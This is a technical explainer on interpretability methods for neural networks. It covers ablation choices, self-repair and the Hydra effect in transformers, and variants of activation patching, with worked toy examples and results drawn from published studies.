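Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm a network's performance. Deletion removes whatever information h(x) carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the later layers process x as if it were a different input, or give them a contradictory mixture of information that never occurred in training. A researcher who wants to know how important a component is usually wants to measure deletion alone.

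Resampling can also cause spoofing. Suppose that units a and b are always equal, either both +1 or both −1, and that y = a × b, so y is always 1. If a researcher resamples b, the units disagree half the time, a combination that never normally occurs even though each value does, and y is then −1.

The table shows the average squared change in y for all three toy networks, with b as the ablated unit in the last one.

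| Network | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 3u + h − 5 | about 25 | at most 0.01 | at most 0.02 | at most 0.01 |
| y = \|h\| | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y = a × b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The optimal constants are 5 in the first network, either −1 or +1 in the second, and 0 in the third. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage than the optimal constant. A random replacement's expected damage is an average over the constants it might draw, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best of them. They therefore attribute any damage beyond what the optimal constant causes to spoofing.

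In a real network, they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent to reduce the damage. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same approach, with up to 1,000 training steps.

Li and Janson tested the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. So on this task, most of the damage from the usual methods came from the replacement value rather than the loss of information.

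The choice of method also affected how good a known circuit looked. Li and Janson kept the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand for this task and ablated everything else. Under mean ablation, resampling and patching from matched prompts, automated searches found smaller circuits with 84–85% less damage than the hand-found one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less damage. The earlier researchers had studied the task closely, so they more plausibly found a nearly optimal circuit than missed most of it.

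Noise can also make localization less precise. In one method for locating factual recall, researchers disrupt the tokens that name a subject, restore a few layers' original activations, and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. With noise as the disruption, restoring five neighbouring attention layers in GPT-2 XL recovered at most 20.2%. With an optimal constant instead, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while the average for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 was 1.7%, down from 7.0% with noise.

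Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because every possible constant might give the later layers some false information. Optimal ablation measures only the damage that remains when the best constant replaces a component's output. In the network with y = |h|, that damage is zero, although y would collapse if h were 0. A component that always supplies the same essential value also gets a score of zero, because the optimal constant is that same value.

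### The Hydra effect

Even with a good replacement value, ablating a layer changes the inputs to later layers and therefore their outputs. McGrath and colleagues studied these changes by comparing two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the change in a logit when the layer's output changes and every other layer keeps its normal output. Direct logit attribution closely estimates this effect from a run with no intervention. The total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, also includes the effect of changes in the later layers.

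They ran their 7-billion-weight model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with outputs it had produced on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt layers that depend on it.

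To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all the others. On one prompt, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20 and left those of the other attention layers almost unchanged. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

Late MLPs also compensated. In undisturbed runs, they often lowered the logit of the top answer, an effect called erasure. When an ablation removed an attention layer that had been raising this logit, the MLPs lowered it less.

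The total compensation is the sum of these changes in direct effect. It was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Attention layers did more of the compensating after ablations of earlier layers, and MLPs did nearly all of it after ablations of layer 23.

Researchers first saw such behaviour in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout had caused it. Dropout switches off random activations during training, which favours networks that still work with parts missing. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so it can arise without it.

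### What causes the compensation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text from the models' training data. They ablated a head and subtracted the change in its direct effect on the correct token's logit from the total change in that logit. If a head normally adds 0.5 directly to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

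Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism could explain such noisy results.

Part of the effect comes from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its scale. When a head strongly raises the score of the right token, its output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it tends to reduce the scale and enlarge the remaining contributions. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. How often the scale falls depends on the type of ablation. For one head in a small model, it fell on 91% of the tested tokens with resampling and on all of them with zero ablation.

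Another cause is that the ablation removes something that later components were counteracting. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7. Together they add 0.3. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1. Rushing and Nanda found small groups of neurons that behave like this, with different neurons involved on different prompts. *Copy Suppression* (2023), by McDougall and colleagues, attributes 39% of the self-repair on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small to two attention heads of this kind, which normally lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict.

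After a component is removed, other heads begin to do more of what it did. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and earlier researchers had identified eight backups for them. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

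The growth of the backups' contribution alone doesn't show that it protected the answer, so Gong and colleagues removed the main heads again while holding the backups at their normal outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that disturbed the output about as much, the same backups didn't stand out, so the result isn't a general reaction to damage.

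Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each cause contributes. For heads that retrieve the right name, they write

harm = D − R − B − N,

where D is the direct contribution lost, R is the release of suppression, B is the net change in all the other components, and N is the effect of normalisation. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the repair came to 0.97. Suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the other components for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14.

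### Self-repair across models

Gupta and colleagues also compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they zeroed enough name-retrieving heads to remove 0.5 from the logit difference. The model with 410 million weights repaired the whole loss, recovering about 0.55. In the model with 12 billion weights, about 0.38 of the loss remained. The smaller model normally suppresses the right name much more, by about 1.1 compared with 0.2, so it can recover more by reducing that suppression.

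This is evidence that self-repair is not a fixed property of transformers, and it suggests ablations may be less misleading in larger models. But it concerns only one task, and a model with 12 billion weights is small by current standards. Gupta and colleagues report the same trend in another model family, OPT.

Self-repair also occurs outside GPT-2 and Pythia. Gong and colleagues tested eight models from six other architecture families, and in every one, the heads their method chose filled gaps in a circuit better than random heads did. Their wider evidence is weaker, since across four types of circuit in GPT-2 small, the method's scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did.

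*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports a similar recovery in models that make predictions from tables of data. Performance recovered after the researchers skipped middle or late layers, but mostly not after they skipped early ones.

Some searches for backups have found none. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits in four models for the concept of being alive. After removing each circuit, the researchers ran the same search on what was left and found no compact replacement. They note that their search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

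### Ordinary operation or a response to the edit

McGrath and colleagues find it puzzling that a network can cope with losing a head, since this never happens in normal use. They suggest that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would favour networks that can cope, but they stress that this is a conjecture. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some of this self-repair may be an uninteresting result of putting the network into states it never reaches by itself.

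Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a network's response to ablation is mostly something it was already doing. They gave four instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, pairs of otherwise identical statements, one true and one false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the model's verdict on whether a statement was true. They then changed those neurons' activations in steps along a scale λ, where λ = 1 is a neuron's normal value, λ = −1 is its value for the other statement in the pair, and λ = 0 is halfway between.

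If a later unit switches on only when the neuron's signal disappears, its contribution to the verdict should stay flat at first and then rise. If the unit always opposes the neuron, its contribution should follow a straight line,

contribution = own + γλ,

with a negative slope γ. For example, a unit with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in a normal run and 1 at λ = 0. An ablation that sets λ to 0 shows only that the contribution rose by 3, which could easily look like a backup switching on.

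Of the 81 later units the researchers examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the neuron. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two values in between fairly well. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in those units, although other smooth curves might fit too. The evidence covers one task, and the researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

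Their scale may also explain some of the noise in earlier results. In zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling, λ varies from prompt to prompt, so the same procedure removes more of the signal on some prompts than on others.

Recordings of undisturbed runs also show layers opposing each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The pattern appeared only later in training. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

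The word "correct" may be too strong for this cancellation. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) traces part of it to MLPs that shrink every direction in the residual stream, not just what the previous layer wrote. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, which shows clear self-repair, so it can't be the only explanation for self-repair.

These findings suggest that the suppression involved in self-repair is part of ordinary operation, since it is present in undisturbed runs and an ablation only reveals it. The change in normalisation scale seems to be largely a consequence of the ablation. When Ahmad and colleagues instead replaced one natural value with another, the change in scale explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked.

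Backup heads contributed 0.57 to the logit difference while the main heads were intact, and Rushing and Nanda note that these heads also copy names in ordinary runs on other text. They therefore normally copy names, but on these prompts much of their contribution appears only after the main heads are removed.

### What an ablation can show

If ablating a component has no effect, this is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it, because other components may compensate. In the same way, a hospital's lights may stay on when its mains supply is cut because it has a generator. Removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference by just 11%, although they contribute much of it in an undisturbed run.

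Ablating each component separately may not reveal the problem. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely inactive backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations and gradients, and no effect when ablated alone. Researchers can tell them apart by removing the main component first. Redundant parts cause similar trouble for patching, as the next section explains.

A null result is more convincing if the component's direct effect is also small, if the ablation still changes nothing when the researcher holds later components at their normal outputs, and if ablating the component together with likely backups does no extra damage. The result should also hold on several kinds of input, since ablation in the bracket networks mainly changed answers on unfamiliar strings.

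Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about self-repair when finding circuits, because it is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. An important head often still stands out when self-repair halves its measured effect. Ablation is less reliable for judging borderline components or comparing the sizes of two effects.

A large effect shows that the output depends on the component under that replacement, but researchers still need a control edit of the same size to check whether any disturbance that large would have a similar effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used random replacements matched in size in an image model, and found that the amount of compensation depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

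Anyone who calls a component necessary therefore needs to specify the inputs, the replacement, and whether the later layers' activations could change in response. GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" without the three name movers, so they aren't individually or jointly necessary for that preference, but they contribute to it whenever the network runs normally.

Even if every test shows that a component is necessary, its function could be almost anything. If the model fails on the sentences about Mary and John after an ablation, the ablation may have removed a head that copies the name, an earlier head that determines where the copying head attends, or a constant that the later layers need for every sentence.

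## Replacing an activation by patching

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one prompt with the activation the same component computed on another. The researcher chooses two prompts that differ in a single fact, which makes patching more selective than ablation. An ablation removes everything a component contributes, so it can't show which part the network needed.

### Three runs on a pair of prompts

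Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure for the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher wants to know which activations carry the information that separates "Paris" from "Rome", and she runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and she saves its activations.
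2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and she records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but she overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run. The later layers compute the rest as usual.

She takes the logit difference (LD) between "Paris" and "Rome" in each run and calculates

effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

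Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 2.6 in the patched run. The effect is (2.6 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.8, so patching this one activation closed 80% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs. An effect of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it restored the clean value. A patch that lowered the logit difference to −4.4 would have an effect of −0.2.

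The researcher repeats the patched run for each component she is studying, such as each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, and averages the effects over many pairs of prompts. It helps to use each pair in both directions, because the model may favor one answer regardless of the prompt. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda found that GPT-2 small has a fixed preference for "John" over "Mary" of about 1 logit, out of a total logit difference of 3 on his prompts. Swapping the names in half the prompts cancels this preference.

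The two prompts should also line up token by token, because the researcher copies an activation from a position in one run to the same position in the other. *Week 5*, a lesson from a Northeastern University course on interpretability, recommends pairing "France" with "Germany" but not with "The United States of America".

### What the pair of prompts isolates

When a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations carry the language of the sentence, the landmark, and that the sentence is about a location. Ablating a component that carries any of these can damage the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how to separate them with a second prompt. "The Louvre is in" has the same language and form, so a patch from it changes only the landmark. A patch from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language instead. Comparing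 "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" shows where the model determines which fact to recall.

Patching can't find anything that works the same way on both prompts. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people, but not the ones that determine that the answer should be a country.

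Even one simple task can have several corrupted prompts. In the clean prompt about Mary and John, the names appear in the order "John and Mary … John", and the right answer is "Mary", the second name.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John, the first name | The answer and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | John, the second name | The answer only |
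| Alice and Bob … Carol | None | All the names, and whether a name repeats |

How the prompt is changed affects which heads appear important. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the last name in the prompt, as in the first row, patching detected one of GPT-2 small's three name movers, using the logit difference as the metric. When they instead corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence, nearly every version of the method detected all three.

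Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with prompts that differ only slightly, because small differences narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a complete circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit supposedly handles.

### Denoising and noising

Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, as above, is called denoising, and it shows which activations can restore the clean behaviour. Noising is copying corrupted activations into the clean run to see which ones break the behaviour.

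The two directions can give opposite results. Suppose a network has two units, a and b, which are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The table shows the output if the network computes "a OR b" and if it computes "a AND b".

| Run | a | b | a OR b | a AND b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noising a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

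In the OR network, denoising a raises the output from 0 to 1, but noising a leaves it at 1. In the AND network, denoising a leaves the output at 0, but noising a lowers it from 1 to 0. The same is true of b. A researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither unit matters in the OR network, and one who used only denoising would conclude the same about the AND network.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, treats an unchanged output after denoising as a sign that the relevant information was somewhere else. The AND network is a counterexample, because unit a carries relevant information but restoring it has no effect while b is still corrupted.

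Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate noising and denoising with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the score for "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompts are random words. With noising, we find that the head, the neuron and both input words are necessary. If we denoise one component at a time, we find only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves a random word in place of "Peace".

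The neuron's clean activation already reflects everything the head and the input words contributed. Copying that activation restores the answer but doesn't show how the network produced the answer. The same applies to any activation late in a network, so a large denoising effect there is often unsurprising.

### Causes that single patches miss

In the OR network, either unit is enough to produce the output, which philosophers call overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability methods systematically miss such causes because they usually test what would happen without one component. In his example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds that neither rock broke it.

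When a unit's output levels off, removing an earlier neuron can have little effect on it, even if that neuron alone could produce most of the output. Suppose either of two neurons alone would raise a later unit to 0.95, and both together raise it to 0.99. Removing one neuron then lowers the later unit by only 0.04.

Mueller distinguishes this from preemption, in which Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have. He classifies the backup heads involved in self-repair as preemption.

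He recommends testing in both directions, by switching off active components and switching on inactive ones. This works for the OR and AND networks but not for every combination of them. Suppose a network computes "(a OR b) AND (c OR d)", and all four units are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Denoising a leaves the output at 0, because c and d are still 0. Noising a leaves it at 1, because b is still 1. By symmetry, patching any single unit in either direction leaves the output unchanged, so these tests miss all four units, although denoising a and c together restores the output.

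Only testing every combination is guaranteed to find the whole mechanism, but GPT-2 small has about 10,000 pairs of heads and far too many larger sets to test. Researchers can test selected sets instead. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) patches each set of heads in both directions and scores it by how much of an effect it removes and how much it recovers.

It isn't clear how often true overdetermination occurs. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same answer, their contributions usually add up, so each one still makes a measurable difference.

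### Interaction effects

The gap between noising and denoising can be measured. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, do this by comparing four runs. Let Y(r, m) be the output when the network processes prompt r and one component's activation comes from prompt m, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Then

denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

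interaction = noising effect − denoising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0).

For unit a in the AND network, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. In the OR network, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the network added a and b, the interaction would be 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. A positive interaction means the component matters more when the rest of the network is processing the clean prompt, and a negative one means it matters less.

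Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect "pure" and treat the noising effect as this pure effect plus an interaction. The name is slightly misleading, because the denoising effect also depends on the rest of the network, which is processing the corrupted prompt when the component's effect is measured.

They also show what controls the size of the interaction. Let z be the residual stream in the corrupted run, just after the component has written to it. Let δ_M be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_B the difference in the rest of the stream. The four runs pass z, z + δ_M, z + δ_B and z + δ_M + δ_B to the later layers. If Ψ is the function that these layers compute from the stream to the logit difference, then

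interaction = [Ψ(z + δ_M + δ_B) − Ψ(z + δ_B)] − [Ψ(z + δ_M) − Ψ(z)].

Each bracket is the effect of adding δ_M, with and without δ_B. If Ψ is linear, the brackets are equal and the interaction is zero. If Ψ curves, its slope in the direction of δ_M can change as the stream moves along δ_B. Adding up these changes over the region between the four points gives

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B, and |interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · K,

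where H is the average matrix of second derivatives over that region and K is the greatest curvature in it. For example, if Ψ(z) = z², z = 0 and both differences are 1, the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2. If both differences are 2, it is 16 − 4 − 4 + 0 = 8. Prompts that produce very different activations therefore allow larger interactions, although they don't guarantee them. When the researchers moved the activations of six heads in GPT-2 small gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, the interactions grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

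They then ranked all of the model's heads by noising effect and by denoising effect. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task in GPT-2 small | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, with one word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Mary and John, with the names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Giving a plausible end date | 0.513 |
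| Mary and John, with three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The rankings agreed best when the prompts were most alike. In larger models they were sometimes only weakly correlated, at 0.15 for the three unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the dates in GPT-2 XL.

Noising and denoising give different results even for heads whose roles researchers already know. On 1,000 pairs with unrelated names, one name mover had a denoising effect of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, which left a noising effect of only 0.294. It ranked first by denoising and twelfth by noising. Nine heads that help the model detect a repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 by noising, but most had almost no denoising effect, because they depend on other heads being active at the same time.

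Effects measured one head at a time also don't add up to the effect of a group. Noising the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is noised, so a result from one condition would be wrong for the other.

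A negative interaction is a sign of redundancy in the OR network, but it did not reliably identify which backup heads' effects depended on the name movers. Three backup heads with negative interactions had almost the same effect whether or not the researchers noised the name movers. The effect of another backup head, whose interaction was close to zero, rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were noised. The interaction score compares a head with the entire rest of the network, so finding out which heads it depends on requires patching specific groups.

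Researchers may miss these problems when they test their methods on artificial networks. Some benchmarks use transformers whose weights are compiled from a short program rather than learned through training. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction in 99 of 129 such networks.

### Path patching

Patching a component normally changes everything that later layers compute from it. Path patching lets the new value reach only one chosen destination, which shows whether a particular connection matters.

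This is easy in a transformer because each component's input is a sum. The researcher subtracts one component's original vector from the destination's input and adds the replacement, while all other components still receive the original. In the worked example of direct logit attribution, removing head A lowered the logit difference from 6 to −1, partly through the MLP. Suppose head A writes (0, 0) on another prompt. Patching in this value then has the same effect as removing the head.

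| Where head A's new value goes | Final stream | Logit difference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | (7, 1) | 6 | 0 |
| Only the final sum | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Only the MLP | (4, 2) | 2 | 4 |
| Both | (0, 1) | −1 | 7 |

An ordinary patch gives only the last row, while path patching also gives the two in the middle.

Heimersheim and Nanda use the method to distinguish two structures that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B takes A's result as input and strengthens or weakens it.

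Because there are far more connections than components, researchers often automate the search. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a method that starts at the output, patches each incoming connection, and keeps those whose patching noticeably changes the model's output. It then does the same for the components those connections come from.

Even if each step in a chain affects the next, the first step may not affect the last. Mueller gives the example of a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Likewise, component A can affect component B, and B can affect the output, without A making any difference to the output.

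A search that keeps only components that affect the final answer can miss how the network produces an intermediate result. Earlier researchers had found a feature in Pythia 70M, a small language model, that helps it continue numbered lists, but their circuit didn't show what activated this feature. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on this feature's activation instead of on the final answer. He found a chain from features for individual numbers to features for sequences of numbers to features for increasing sequences.

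### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for each component and each pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. Nanda runs the model on the clean and corrupted prompts, then makes one backward pass through the corrupted run to get the gradient of the logit difference with respect to every activation. For an activation h, the estimated change in the logit difference is

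(h_clean − h_corrupted) · ∂LD/∂h,

with the gradient taken at the corrupted value. Testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take 120,000 patched runs, and Nanda estimates that the gradient method is about 30,000 times faster. He admits that this comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would first test whole layers and then look more closely at the important ones.

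The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between the corrupted value and the clean one. Suppose the logit difference equals h², where h is the activation. If h is 1 in the corrupted run and 1.1 in the clean run, the estimate is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, close to the true change of 0.21. If h is instead 3 in the clean run, the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, but the true change is 8. Nanda found the method reasonably accurate for small activations, such as the output of one head, and poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

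*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that attribution patching's errors are concentrated in a few places. In one test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. The components' errors on one set of prompts also correlated strongly with their errors on another, so a few exact patches can help correct the estimates.

Nanda recommends using attribution patching to explore and exact patches to check the most important results. These checks catch components that the estimate wrongly includes, but not ones it wrongly leaves out, which he considers the more serious mistake. Attribution patching also estimates each patch's effect with everything else held fixed, so it can't show how two patches would interact.

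### The choice of corruption and metric

Early patching studies differed in how they corrupted prompts and how they measured the result. Zhang and Nanda compared the main options to see how much these choices affected the findings.

The method described earlier for locating factual recall adds random noise to the vectors for the important words instead of replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". In the MLPs of GPT-2 XL, it gave a clear peak around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the words instead, the peak was hardly noticeable. Across settings, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as those from replacing words.

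On the sentences about Mary and John, noise also disrupted heads that the researchers didn't mean to test. The name movers normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name, but with noise they put 0.26 on it and 0.21 on the wrong name. Restoring the heads that guide the name movers recovered all of the logit difference after a word replacement, but only about half after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words where possible, because the corrupted prompt is then an ordinary sentence. They don't claim that all results with noise are wrong. On some arithmetic tasks, word replacement gave the sharper peaks.

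The choice of metric can hide a component. After a word replacement, the probability of the right name in GPT-2 small averaged only 0.03, so no patch could lower this average by more than 0.03. One of the two heads that suppress the right name had an effect of −0.022, too small to reach the detection threshold of about −0.027. Measuring the logit difference, which has no such lower limit, revealed both heads.

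Probabilities also exaggerate some effects and hide others. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Accuracy is even coarser, because it changes only when a patch makes the right answer score highest. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer the logit difference for exploration, but it can also rise when a patch breaks the model. In the Eiffel Tower example, the corrupted run has a logit difference of −3. A patch that broke the model so that it scored "Paris" and "Rome" equally would raise this to 0 and have an effect of 3/7, or 0.43. To rule this out, the researcher can check that the logit for "Paris" went up.

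Patching several layers at once exaggerates effects in another way. When Zhang and Nanda restored groups of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLPs, the highest effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of patching the same layers separately. Such a result applies to the whole group, and the middle layer may contribute little by itself.

### Using paraphrases instead of matched pairs

Since the results depend so much on the corrupted prompt, some researchers have tried to do without it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, propose spectral circuit analysis, which uses several wordings of the same prompt. (This is a different Zhang from Nanda's co-author.)

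They use 100 prompts per task, with five paraphrases of each. For every prompt, they compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights and average it over the paraphrases, so that wording differences partly cancel. They then take the 100 averaged gradients for one layer's attention heads or MLP and apply singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors. A head gets a high score if its weights contribute strongly to these directions and the layer's gradients consistently point the same way.

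On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the resulting rankings did about as well as three versions of attribution patching. On four of those tasks, they did better within the first ten heads. On the sentences about Mary and John, the top ten heads all belonged to the known circuit of 26 heads. Zhang and colleagues also found nine heads in the first three layers that helped on all 12 tasks they compared.

These scores mostly show that the method's rankings are useful. They are weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that the method is consistent across wordings and tasks. A direct test of consistency across wordings would compare the rankings from separate sets of paraphrases. If the model uses different heads for different wordings, averaging could hide that. The method also avoids matched pairs only during the search, since the researchers still judged the rankings by patching between clean and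 corrupted prompts.

### What a positive result establishes

In one of Nanda's examples, the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the corrupted prompt ends with "Mary gave the bag to" instead. He patched the whole residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In early layers, only a patch at the second mention of the subject restored the answer "Mary". In later layers, only a patch at the final token did. The shift between positions happened around layers 7 and 8.

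These patching results show where the information about the repeated name is and roughly when it moves, but not what the model does with it. The model might detect the repetition early and then send the final position a signal to avoid that name. Or it might copy the name itself to the final position and only there choose the other one. Both would give the same patching results, and Nanda could tell them apart only because other experiments had already examined the individual heads.

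A positive result therefore shows that this activation carries information that changes this output for these pairs of prompts. If the researcher copied a whole vector, the result doesn't show which part of it mattered, and finding that part requires patching a subspace. The result also doesn't show that the patched state could occur naturally. One layer may hold information about the Eiffel Tower while the input still names the Colosseum, and perhaps no ordinary prompt produces that combination, even though each activation in the patched run comes from an ordinary prompt or is computed from activations that do.

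## When an intervention creates a state the network never reaches by itself

Many interventions change only part of an activation vector or add something to it, which can produce a vector that no ordinary input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such vectors divergent representations. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, they study how often interventions produce these vectors and when this makes the results misleading.

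### Mixing parts of two natural activations

Suppose a layer computes two numbers, and its natural activations fill a disc with centre c and radius r. A researcher takes two of them from the edge, a source at c + (r, 0) and a target at c + (0, r). She copies the first number from the source and keeps the target's second number, which gives c + (r, r). The distance of this point from the centre is

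√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r,

so it lies outside the disc, although each of its two numbers occurs naturally.

For a source c + u and a target c + v, the patched point is c + (u₁, v₂), which is outside the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² > r². If the natural activations are spread evenly over the disc and the researcher picks pairs at random, about 9.5% of the patched points fall outside it.

Grant and colleagues prove that patching between any two states in the natural set always produces another state in the set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Any such combination can be built by patching in one coordinate at a time, so if no patch leaves the set, the finished combination must be in it. A disc fails this condition, and so does any network in which two units are always equal. In these cases, the proof shows that some patches will leave the natural set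 if a researcher tries enough pairs, but not how far outside it they will land or whether that matters.

### How far real interventions go

Grant and colleagues measured divergence in language models with the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set have to move to match the points in another. Two samples of natural activations also differ a little, so the researchers used the distance between such samples as a baseline.

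In tests of three intervention methods, all three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than the baseline was. The first method, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between two average activations, and it was applied in Llama 3 8B Instruct at four token positions in 100 contexts. The second replaced 2,000 activations in the same model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. The third was Boundless DAS, a version of distributed alignment search, and the comparison used 1,000 activations it produced in a model with 7 billion weights.

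Grant and colleagues say that this doesn't make the methods invalid or the claims based on them wrong. The Earth Mover's Distance compares whole sets of activations, so it doesn't show which individual edits are unnatural or whether later layers respond to the difference.

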